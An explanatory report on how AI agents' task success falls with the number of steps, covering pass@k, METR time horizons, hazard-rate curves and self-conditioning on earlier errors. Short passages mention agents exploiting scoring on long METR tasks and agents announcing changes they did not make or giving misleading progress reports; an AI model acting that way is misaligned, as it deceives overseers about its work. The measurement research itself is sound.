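# How the reliability of AI agents changes with the number of steps, and how reporting affects it

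## What counts as a step, a chain and a report

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model specifies an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there until the task ends. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and move information between systems. Most of this work takes many operations, and later operations often depend on earlier results, so one error can spoil everything after it. Research on agent reliability examines how often agents finish such work correctly and how that changes as the work gets longer. During a run, agents also write notes, plans, saved states and messages to the people they work for. This writing may help or hinder the work, and it may or may not give those people an accurate account of the run.

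"Turn", "checkpoint" and "task length" each have more than one meaning in recent work, so two figures that look comparable may count different things. One small task is enough to show how the meanings differ.

### Eight linked records

Suppose someone asks a delivery firm's agent for the telephone extension of the office handling customer C-114's latest order. No record lists both the customer and the extension. The agent has to open eight records in order, because each contains the identifier of the next.

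| Step | Record to open | Value to take from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer C-114 | Order 5520 |
| 2 | Order 5520 | Shipment 7731 |
| 3 | Shipment 7731 | Parcel P-08 |
| 4 | Parcel P-08 | Van 36 |
| 5 | Van 36 | Depot D-9 |
| 6 | Depot D-9 | Manager, staff number 402 |
| 7 | Staff number 402 | Office 17 |
| 8 | Office 17 | Extension 4417 |

The model only produces text, so the harness, the software around the model, has to open the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the lookup could run the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function (here, "open record C-114"). The harness runs the function, adds the result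 to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message and no tool call. That message contains the final answer, 4417, and ends the run.

This basic loop doesn't check that the work is complete. If the model wrote "depot D-9 found, three records to go" after the fifth record, without calling a tool, the run would end there.

The prompt grows with every cycle. By the eighth lookup it contains the seven earlier records and the calls that fetched them. The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one query, including both input and output. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Such design choices affect the result, so a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's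 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

Many models also write out reasoning before they reply. Visible reasoning is the part of that text that a person or program outside the model can read, and it may be very little. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that the company's programming interface does not show reasoning tokens, although they still take up room in the context window. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see only a summary, and that in a conversation of several exchanges the reasoning is dropped after each one while the messages stay. Some harnesses work around this. Codex, according to Bolin, sends earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form. If a model notes a shipment number only in its reasoning, a supervisor may therefore be unable to read it, and in some systems the model itself loses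 it.

### Steps, turns and three measures of length

A step is one operation that the task requires. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "retrieve-then-compose", meaning that the agent fetches a piece of information and combines it with what it already has. In the paper's own test, the model looks up numbers and adds them to a running total. In the second row of the table, the agent retrieves by opening order 5520, and composes by picking out the shipment number as the next thing to look up. Chain length, which is eight in this example, is the number of steps in a task whose later steps use the results of earlier ones.

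Sinha and colleagues use "turn" to mean a single interaction with the model, which can contain several steps. If someone pasted all eight records into the prompt and asked for the extension, the model would have to do eight steps in one turn, without any tool calls. Giving it one record at a time would spread the same chain across eight turns. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the agent's closing message, and this may include hundreds of tool calls, so the entire lookup would be one turn. From here on, this report uses Sinha and colleagues' narrower meaning because it is better for counting.

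The task determines the chain length, while the number of calls depends on the agent and its tools. If opening an order also returned its shipment and parcel, six calls would cover the eight steps. An agent that misread the shipment number, opened someone else's shipment, noticed, and went back to the order would need ten calls. In practice, chain length and number of calls can differ widely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 subtasks, which they work through by calling web services. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls. The subtasks have few links between them by design, so a nominal length of 20 does not mean 20 operations that each need the one before.

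The time a skilled human needs for a task is a separate measure. A clerk with a search screen might need five minutes for the eight records. The research organisation METR uses this kind of measure for its "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed 50% of the time. According to a note from METR (2026), the figure describes how much human labour the agent can replace at that success rate. A time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish much faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions.

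Whether the steps depend on each other matters to this measure too. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Looking up the orders of eight unrelated customers is eight short tasks for the same reason. Nobody can split up the chain from C-114 to extension 4417, because the eighth record's identifier is unknown until someone has opened the seventh. That chain is still only a five-minute job, while a debugging task that takes an engineer an afternoon might need only a handful of calls. A finding about one kind of length therefore needs further evidence before it can be applied to another.

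### Success on a step and on a task

Suppose the agent copies the shipment number in step 2 as 7713 instead of 7731. It then opens shipment 7713, reads the parcel number there correctly, and makes no mistakes in the remaining steps, but it ends up at the wrong office and returns the wrong extension. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of steps in which the update is correct, whether or not the state before it was correct. By that definition, the agent got seven of the eight steps right.

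The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task correctly. People often estimate it by multiplying the success rates of the steps, which depends on assumptions about how errors arise and whether agents repair them. Measures also differ on whether a repaired run counts as a success. An agent that noticed the wrong shipment and went back would deliver the right extension, and a grader who looks only at the answer would pass the run. Task accuracy, the corresponding measure in Sinha and colleagues, requires a run with no mistakes.

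Graders also differ in what they inspect. If the task had included changing the delivery address, the agent could have announced the change without making it. *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), therefore requires both a correct final database and a reply that contains the necessary information. Wan and colleagues go further and trace key values back to the service response they should have come from. That would catch an agent that reached the wrong office and happened to find the same extension there.

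Some tests give partial credit, so they need a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets it at 0.75. If a grader gave an eighth of a point for each record and used the same pass mark, an agent that stopped at depot D-9's manager would pass without finding the extension.

Sinha and colleagues define horizon length as the first chain length at which task accuracy drops below a chosen rate, usually 50%. An agent that completes 51% of chains of 14 records and 49% of chains of 15 has a 50% horizon length of 15 steps. The same agent might fall below 80% at only six steps. METR's time horizon follows the same idea, but it measures task length by the time humans take instead of the number of steps, and uses a fitted curve instead of a direct count.

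### One attempt and many

Models produce different outputs on different runs, so evaluators repeat each task and summarise the results with two measures. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits it to a 2021 paper by Chen. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. In both, k is the number of attempts at the task, not the number of steps in each attempt.

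Say the agent tries the eight-record lookup four times and gets it right three times. Four attempts make six possible pairs. Every pair includes at least one success, because only one attempt failed, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Only three of the six pairs consist of two successes, which puts pass^2 at 50%. In general, for n attempts with c successes, and writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates for a single task are:

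- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Evaluators then average over tasks. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, the true values of pass@k and pass^k are 1 − (1 − R)^k and R^k. An agent with R = 75% has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. Its pass@10 is nearly 100%, and its pass^10 is below 6%.

Independence is a strong assumption. When attempts share a cause of success or failure, such as a task that the agent simply cannot do, pass^k comes out at least as high as R^k, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows. Consider two agents on four different lookups:

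| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds 75% of the time on every lookup | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| B: always succeeds on three lookups, never on the fourth | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to reporting average success alone because it cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random. They propose a measure called outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. Agent A scores 0.25 and agent B scores 1. The delivery firm can give B's impossible lookup to a person, but A may fail on any task. METR places its own 50% figure between these two patterns of failure.

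The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does. If a clerk can check a phone extension by dialling it, a few wrong tries do little harm and pass@k is the relevant measure. If the firm sends drivers out without checking the agent's answer, pass^k is the relevant one. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests, labels pass@k capability and pass^k reliability. Many studies report only k = 1, where the two are identical, and often from a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* criticises.

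### Four kinds of writing

"Reporting" can refer to at least four things an agent writes, and they differ in purpose and in reader.

A working record is for the model's own later use. After the third step it might be "C-114, order 5520, shipment 7731, parcel P-08; next, open P-08". The model can keep it in its reasoning, its visible output or a file. Files matter most when the harness clears the whole context. Anthropic describes such resets in an engineering article on long-running agents. A new agent starts from a written handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. It won't have anything missing from the handoff unless it can look it up again.

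A plan comes before the work. For the lookup, it would list the steps from customer to order, from order to shipment, and so on down to the extension. It would contain no order or shipment numbers, because the agent has not yet opened a record. It can also be wrong, for example if the firm has split order 5520 into two shipments and the plan has no instruction for choosing between them. The harness in Anthropic's article includes a separate planning agent, and the harness's designer kept the plan general out of concern that mistakes in the detail would spread into everything built on it.

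A checkpoint is a point at which the harness or the agent saves the state of the run or checks it before work continues. After the fourth record, the harness could store "parcel P-08, van 36" and compare the customer number on the parcel with C-114. A mismatch would expose the misread shipment number halfway through the chain, and the agent could return to the last good state. Saving the state without this check would not expose the error. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) uses "checkpoint" differently, to mean a moment when the agent is due to report.

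An agent writes a progress report for a person or the harness, such as "five of eight records opened, no problems so far". Wang and colleagues ask agents in customer-service tasks to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, which mean that the agent is still gathering information, is ready to act, has changed something but not finished, or is done. They compare the tag with the actual state of the system, which they reconstruct without relying on what the agent says. For the lookup, the harness's log of calls would allow the same check.

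A single sentence can belong to more than one category. "Parcel P-08 is in van 36, four records left" is a progress report to the supervisor who reads it. It also stays in the context, where the model can use it as a working record. If the van number is wrong, the model may pick up the error from its own report.

Reporting raises two questions. The first is whether writing reports changes the task success rate. Notes could help by keeping the needed value easy to find. They could also do harm by filling the context window, preserving a mistake, or ending the run early when the model sends a message instead of a tool call. A fair test gives the same agent the same tasks and varies only the reporting style, meaning what the agent has to write, in what form, where and how often.

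The other question is whether a supervisor learns the true state of the run from the report, which depends a good deal on its wording. After the slip in step 2, "five of eight records opened" is an accurate count, but four of the steps it counts have produced nothing useful. A supervisor who wants to know whether the agent is still following the right customer's records needs a report on that, or a check that does not depend on the agent.

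## How success falls when steps fail at a fixed or changing rate

In the eight-record lookup, a single misread shipment number led to the wrong extension. If every error makes the final answer wrong and the agent never corrects one, it has to complete all eight steps without an error. Its chance of success falls as the number of steps grows, at a rate that depends on the risk of error at each step and on how many errors it can correct.

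### Multiplying step accuracies

Let p be the step accuracy, and assume that it is the same at every step and doesn't depend on the outcomes of the other steps. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n. The agent completes the eight-record lookup 92% of the time if its step accuracy is 99%, but only 66% of the time if it is 95%.

| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | First length below 50% |
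|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column is the 50% horizon length. For any required success rate s, taking logarithms of p^n = s gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula.

For small error rates, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten errors and makes the horizon about ten times as long. A stricter target for overall success also shortens the horizon sharply. At 99% per step, an agent can do 22 steps with a target of 80%, but only one with a target of 99%.

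Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. For the horizon to double from 64 steps to 128, step accuracy has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling it again, to 256 steps, requires a rise to only 99.7%. On a test of single steps, gains this small look as if progress has stopped. Such a test also measures the horizon poorly. An agent with 99% step accuracy would answer 100 separate one-step questions correctly 37% of the time, so a perfect score could come from that agent or from one with ten times its horizon.

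Multiplication gives the exact chance of completing a chain if each factor is the chance of getting that step right given that all earlier steps were right. Replacing these factors with one average can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the delivery firm's lookups involve tidy records, on which the agent makes no errors, and the other half involve confusing ones, on which it gets 98% of steps right. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so p^n predicts 37% success on chains of 100 steps. The true figure is 57%, because the agent completes all the tidy chains and 13% of the confusing ones. Fewer tasks fail when errors cluster in some tasks than when the same number of errors is spread evenly.

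### LeCun's argument and the replies

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, the usual design, have no future. These models produce text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the ones before it. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. On the slide, LeCun described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he proposed is a system that predicts how the world will respond and searches for actions that reach a goal. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a LeCun keynote, records the argument from slides dated July 2023, and LeCun (2024) repeated it in a talk at Harvard.

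If e is 0.1%, the formula gives a success rate of 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. For a 50% success rate over 100,000 tokens, e could be at most about seven in a million.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them. Miranda considers systems in which a verifier, such as a program that checks a proof, guides the model. If a formula that allows for recovery fits the results of these systems better, then (1 − e)^n is the wrong description of them. In an earlier discussion of the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written, so the chance of ending up wrong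 can fall as the text gets longer.

Much of this disagreement arises because e can mean two things. If e counts every false statement the model writes, it may well be large, but many of those statements do no lasting harm. If e counts only tokens after which no continuation could reach a correct answer, the formula holds almost by definition, but e may be tiny, because the model can nearly always continue with "that was wrong, let me redo it". The conclusion that long answers are doomed holds only if errors are both frequent and irreversible. A model trained only on flawless text might come close to meeting that condition, since it would have seen few examples of mistakes being fixed. For an agent, whether an error can be reversed also depends on the task. An agent can rewrite a wrong line of code after a test fails, but it will find it harder to call back a driver who has already left for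 the wrong depot.

### Adding repair

If an agent makes an error on a share e of steps and fixes a share r of those errors before the next step, a share e(1 − r) of steps stays wrong. The effective step accuracy is therefore 1 − e(1 − r). With e = 0.05 and r = 0.8, for example, it is 0.99.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | First length below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
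| 0% | 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 50% | 97.5% | 8% | 28 steps |
| 80% | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 98% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

All four agents in this table make mistakes equally often, but the last has fifty times the horizon of the first because it catches and repairs nearly all its mistakes. A developer can therefore gain as much from a better check as from a better model. Here, repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

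The formula leaves out that an agent reviewing its work may also "correct" something that was right. If it spoils 1% of its correct steps this way, the effective accuracy in the 80% row drops from 99% to about 98%, and the horizon drops from 69 steps to 36. The repair share also depends on whether an error leaves evidence. In the lookup, the agent can catch the wrong shipment by comparing customer numbers only if the later records show them.

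Even with repair, success in this model decays towards zero, but more slowly. It levels off above zero if the agent can go back and fix an old error at any later point. Suppose a run that is on track goes wrong with probability e = 0.05 at each step, and a run that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability q = 0.2 at each step. The chance of being on track is 85% after five steps and 80% after twenty, where it stays. The general limit is q/(q + e). Work on a program with good tests may follow this pattern more closely than p^n, because the agent can return to an early mistake whenever a test exposes it. When the work involves sending messages or moving money, the agent often can't go back and fix a mistake.

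### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely come with a count of their steps, so METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

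The agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results for each agent:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here P is the probability of success and t is the human time. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), and they fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how steeply its success falls. The time horizon for a required success rate is the value of t at which P equals that rate.

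The original study used 170 tasks. Its best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. On the new set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

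This set also soon became too easy for later models. A February progress report by METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents still failed too few of its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from the 14.5 hours first published. The difference comes from a March correction to the regularization, a statistical penalty that restrains the fitted values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to a research note by METR (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

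METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update added much longer tasks. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the task length that leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

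The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Metavert adds that a review found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks above eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring.

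Extrapolation is even less reliable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the data. They fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

METR warns against applying a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR also notes that some work is worth handing to an agent only at success rates of 98% or more. Using a 50% horizon to judge whether an agent can do such work requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

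### A constant hazard rate

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, with time measured by how long a human would take to do the task. The hazard rate, a term from survival analysis, is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. A constant hazard rate is equivalent to p^n with very small steps. If so, the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. This half-life, T, is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T).

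At a fixed failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. This is one explanation for why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do a sixteen-hour one. A fixed rate also sets the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

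Part of Ord's case was that an exponential curve fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the third that an exponential curve predicts, given the noise in the data. Ord's explanation was that a task may consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole, so a longer task has more chances to fail. On this view, the good fit was indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

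The humans in METR's study did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would put them at 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks. The human data may also have mixed people of different ability, with the strong ones keeping the average up on long tasks that the weak ones fail.

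### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one number to Ord's model. This number, the shape parameter k, lets the hazard rate change with length:

success on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

T is still the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rate rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.7, for example, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about 19%.

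Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for humans, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord gave little weight to the better fit alone, because an extra adjustable number always improves the fit, but was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models, so the table includes both 0.6 and 0.7. The table's last row is a version of METR's logistic curve in which the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. That slope makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

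| Curve | Success at 2 × the 50% horizon | Success at 8 × the 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.32 | 1/69 |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 32% | 5% | 0.20 | 1/420 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 35% | 9% | 0.15 | 1/1,160 |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (humans) | 41% | 22% | 0.05 | 1/93,000 |
| Logistic, odds halving | 33% | 11% | 0.25 | 1/99 |

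The human row agrees with Ord's earlier observation that people's success rate was above 20% at twelve hours. The curve gives 22% at that length, which is eight times the human 50% horizon of 1.5 hours.

All five curves pass through 50% at the same task length, and a lower k raises the success rate on longer tasks but lowers it on shorter ones. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 104 seconds. With k = 0.7, the limit is 17 seconds. This difference matters when choosing tasks for an agent that must almost never fail, and which curve is right can't be determined from the data. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve fitted seven others better, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the logistic,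 and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would be hard to measure. METR estimates that the measurement would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and the tasks would have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR fits the whole range with only two numbers, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Moss argues that the published 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude.

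Hamilton also found that newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but k showed no clear trend with capability. The online version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), explains that if a new model halves the hazard rate at every length, the whole curve stretches to twice its width and every horizon doubles, whatever the curve's shape. METR's 50% and 80% horizons did double at almost the same pace in the original study, every 212 and 213 days respectively. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

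### Whether agents become steadier during a run

These curves compare one set of tasks with another set of longer ones, whereas a medical survival curve follows the same patients from month to month. A falling hazard rate therefore can't show that an agent that has survived the first hour of a run is less likely to fail in the second. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the data, they include the agent, the task, the human time and whether each run passed, but not when a failed run went wrong.

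Human time is also a rough guide to an agent's progress through a task. METR says that agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, so the sixtieth minute of a human's work may not correspond to any particular point in the agent's run.

Longer tasks are not always harder, and when they are, the number of steps may have little to do with it. A two-hour task may need an idea that no five-minute task needs. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, and compared this with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for this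 flat stretch predicted success on held-out tasks better than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures the researchers tried.

A flat stretch of this kind looks like a very low hazard rate. If an agent does about as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones, a survival curve implies almost no risk of failure during the extra 28 minutes of work. A simpler explanation is that METR's half-hour tasks happen to be about as hard for models as its two-minute ones.

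Ord pointed out in a footnote to the first essay that mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect, even if the hazard rate is constant on each task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks at every length and four hours on the other half.

| Task length | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
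| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 2% | 59% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 17% |

The apparent hourly risk falls from 45% to 17%, even though the agent's actual risk stays at 75% an hour on hard tasks and 16% an hour on easy ones. The average falls because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind. Fitting a single Weibull curve to the averages would give a k below 1.

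METR's tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. If each run succeeded or failed independently, with a probability set only by the agent and the task's length, an agent's repeated runs on a task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Whether an agent fails therefore depends a good deal on which task it gets, and a failure rate per minute doesn't capture this. The pattern also weakens Ord's original inference about recovery, because an agent that corrects nearly all its mistakes will still fail every time on a task that needs something it can't do.

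To find out whether the risk changes during a run, a researcher has to keep the steps equally hard, vary only their number and record the result of each one. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total test and found that the hazard rate rose, with the models making more errors per step as the task went on.

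## Long lookup tasks done inside the model's context

The running-total test needs no tools, because everything the model has to look up is already in its prompt. The test is much simpler than real agent work, but researchers can control exactly what the model sees before each step.

### The dictionary task

Sinha and colleagues give the model a table of 100 common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn. It has to find the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. With three words from the paper's sample table, a run could begin like this:

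| Turn | Word received | Number in the table | Correct total | Replies after a slip in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

In the last column, the model outputs 67 in turn 2, when the correct total is 57. Its next output, 3, is also the wrong total, but the model looked up the right number, −64, and added it correctly to 67. Turn 3 therefore counts as a correct step in a failed run. The numbers cover a wide range so that a second mistake is unlikely to cancel out the first by chance.

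In most tasks, a model can fail because its plan is bad, because it lacks a fact, or because it slips in carrying out a good plan. Here the incoming words supply the plan and the table supplies all the facts, so the task tests only execution, meaning carrying out steps already chosen. The model can't work ahead, because it doesn't know the next word until it has replied. Sinha and colleagues designed the task partly in response to a claim that reasoning models have only an "illusion of thinking", since they fail when puzzles get longer. In those puzzles, the models followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong, which suggested to Sinha and colleagues that the problem was in execution.

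They published their results in September 2025. The main test used two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were Alibaba's Qwen3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, a horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%.

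Larger models in both families stayed accurate for more steps, even though small models have all the knowledge the task requires. Taking a majority vote over many replies from a smaller model helped only slightly. Roughly a tenth of replies broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did so more often because it wrote out the whole addition instead of only the total. Sinha and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, so a few of the errors had nothing to do with arithmetic.

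They also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number without keeping a total, and at adding two numbers they were given. Keeping a running total was harder. When the models were given each number and had to add it to their own previous total, their accuracy declined slowly, though less than in the full task, where they also had to look up the numbers.

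*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very different task, computing an MD5 checksum (a short fingerprint of a piece of data) through 196 tool calls that depend on each other. One model kept track of the procedure and another did the arithmetic. Most failures happened because the first model misplaced a value, skipped a step or repeated one. Arithmetic errors were rare, and a vote among repeated answers could correct them.

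### Context length and earlier errors

The fall in step accuracy during a run has two possible causes. One is the growing length of the context, since models tend to use long contexts less well. The other is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains its own earlier errors. In a normal run the two increase together, because a longer history usually contains more mistakes.

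Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of context length and earlier errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100, so that every version had the same amount of history. If every earlier reply is correct and the model still does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, the longer context caused the decline. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors must be lowering it further.

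Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and adding errors to the history lowered it further. These drops reflect new errors, because step accuracy does not count a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors lead to new ones because training rewards models for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate.

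*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found both effects in a similar experiment on long written answers. Changing the share of correct statements in a model's earlier output changed the accuracy of what it wrote next. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when that share stayed the same.

Self-conditioning can't raise the hazard rate, because the hazard rate covers only first failures and a run has no errors in its history before its first failure. If one error fails the whole task, only the effect of length can shorten the horizon, and the fall in average step accuracy overstates how quickly the hazard rate rises. Self-conditioning matters after the first error, when the agent might still repair the damage or when the remaining steps have value of their own. An agent that enters 100 unrelated invoices and gets the tenth wrong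 still has 90 useful steps to do, and self-conditioning would make errors in those steps more likely.

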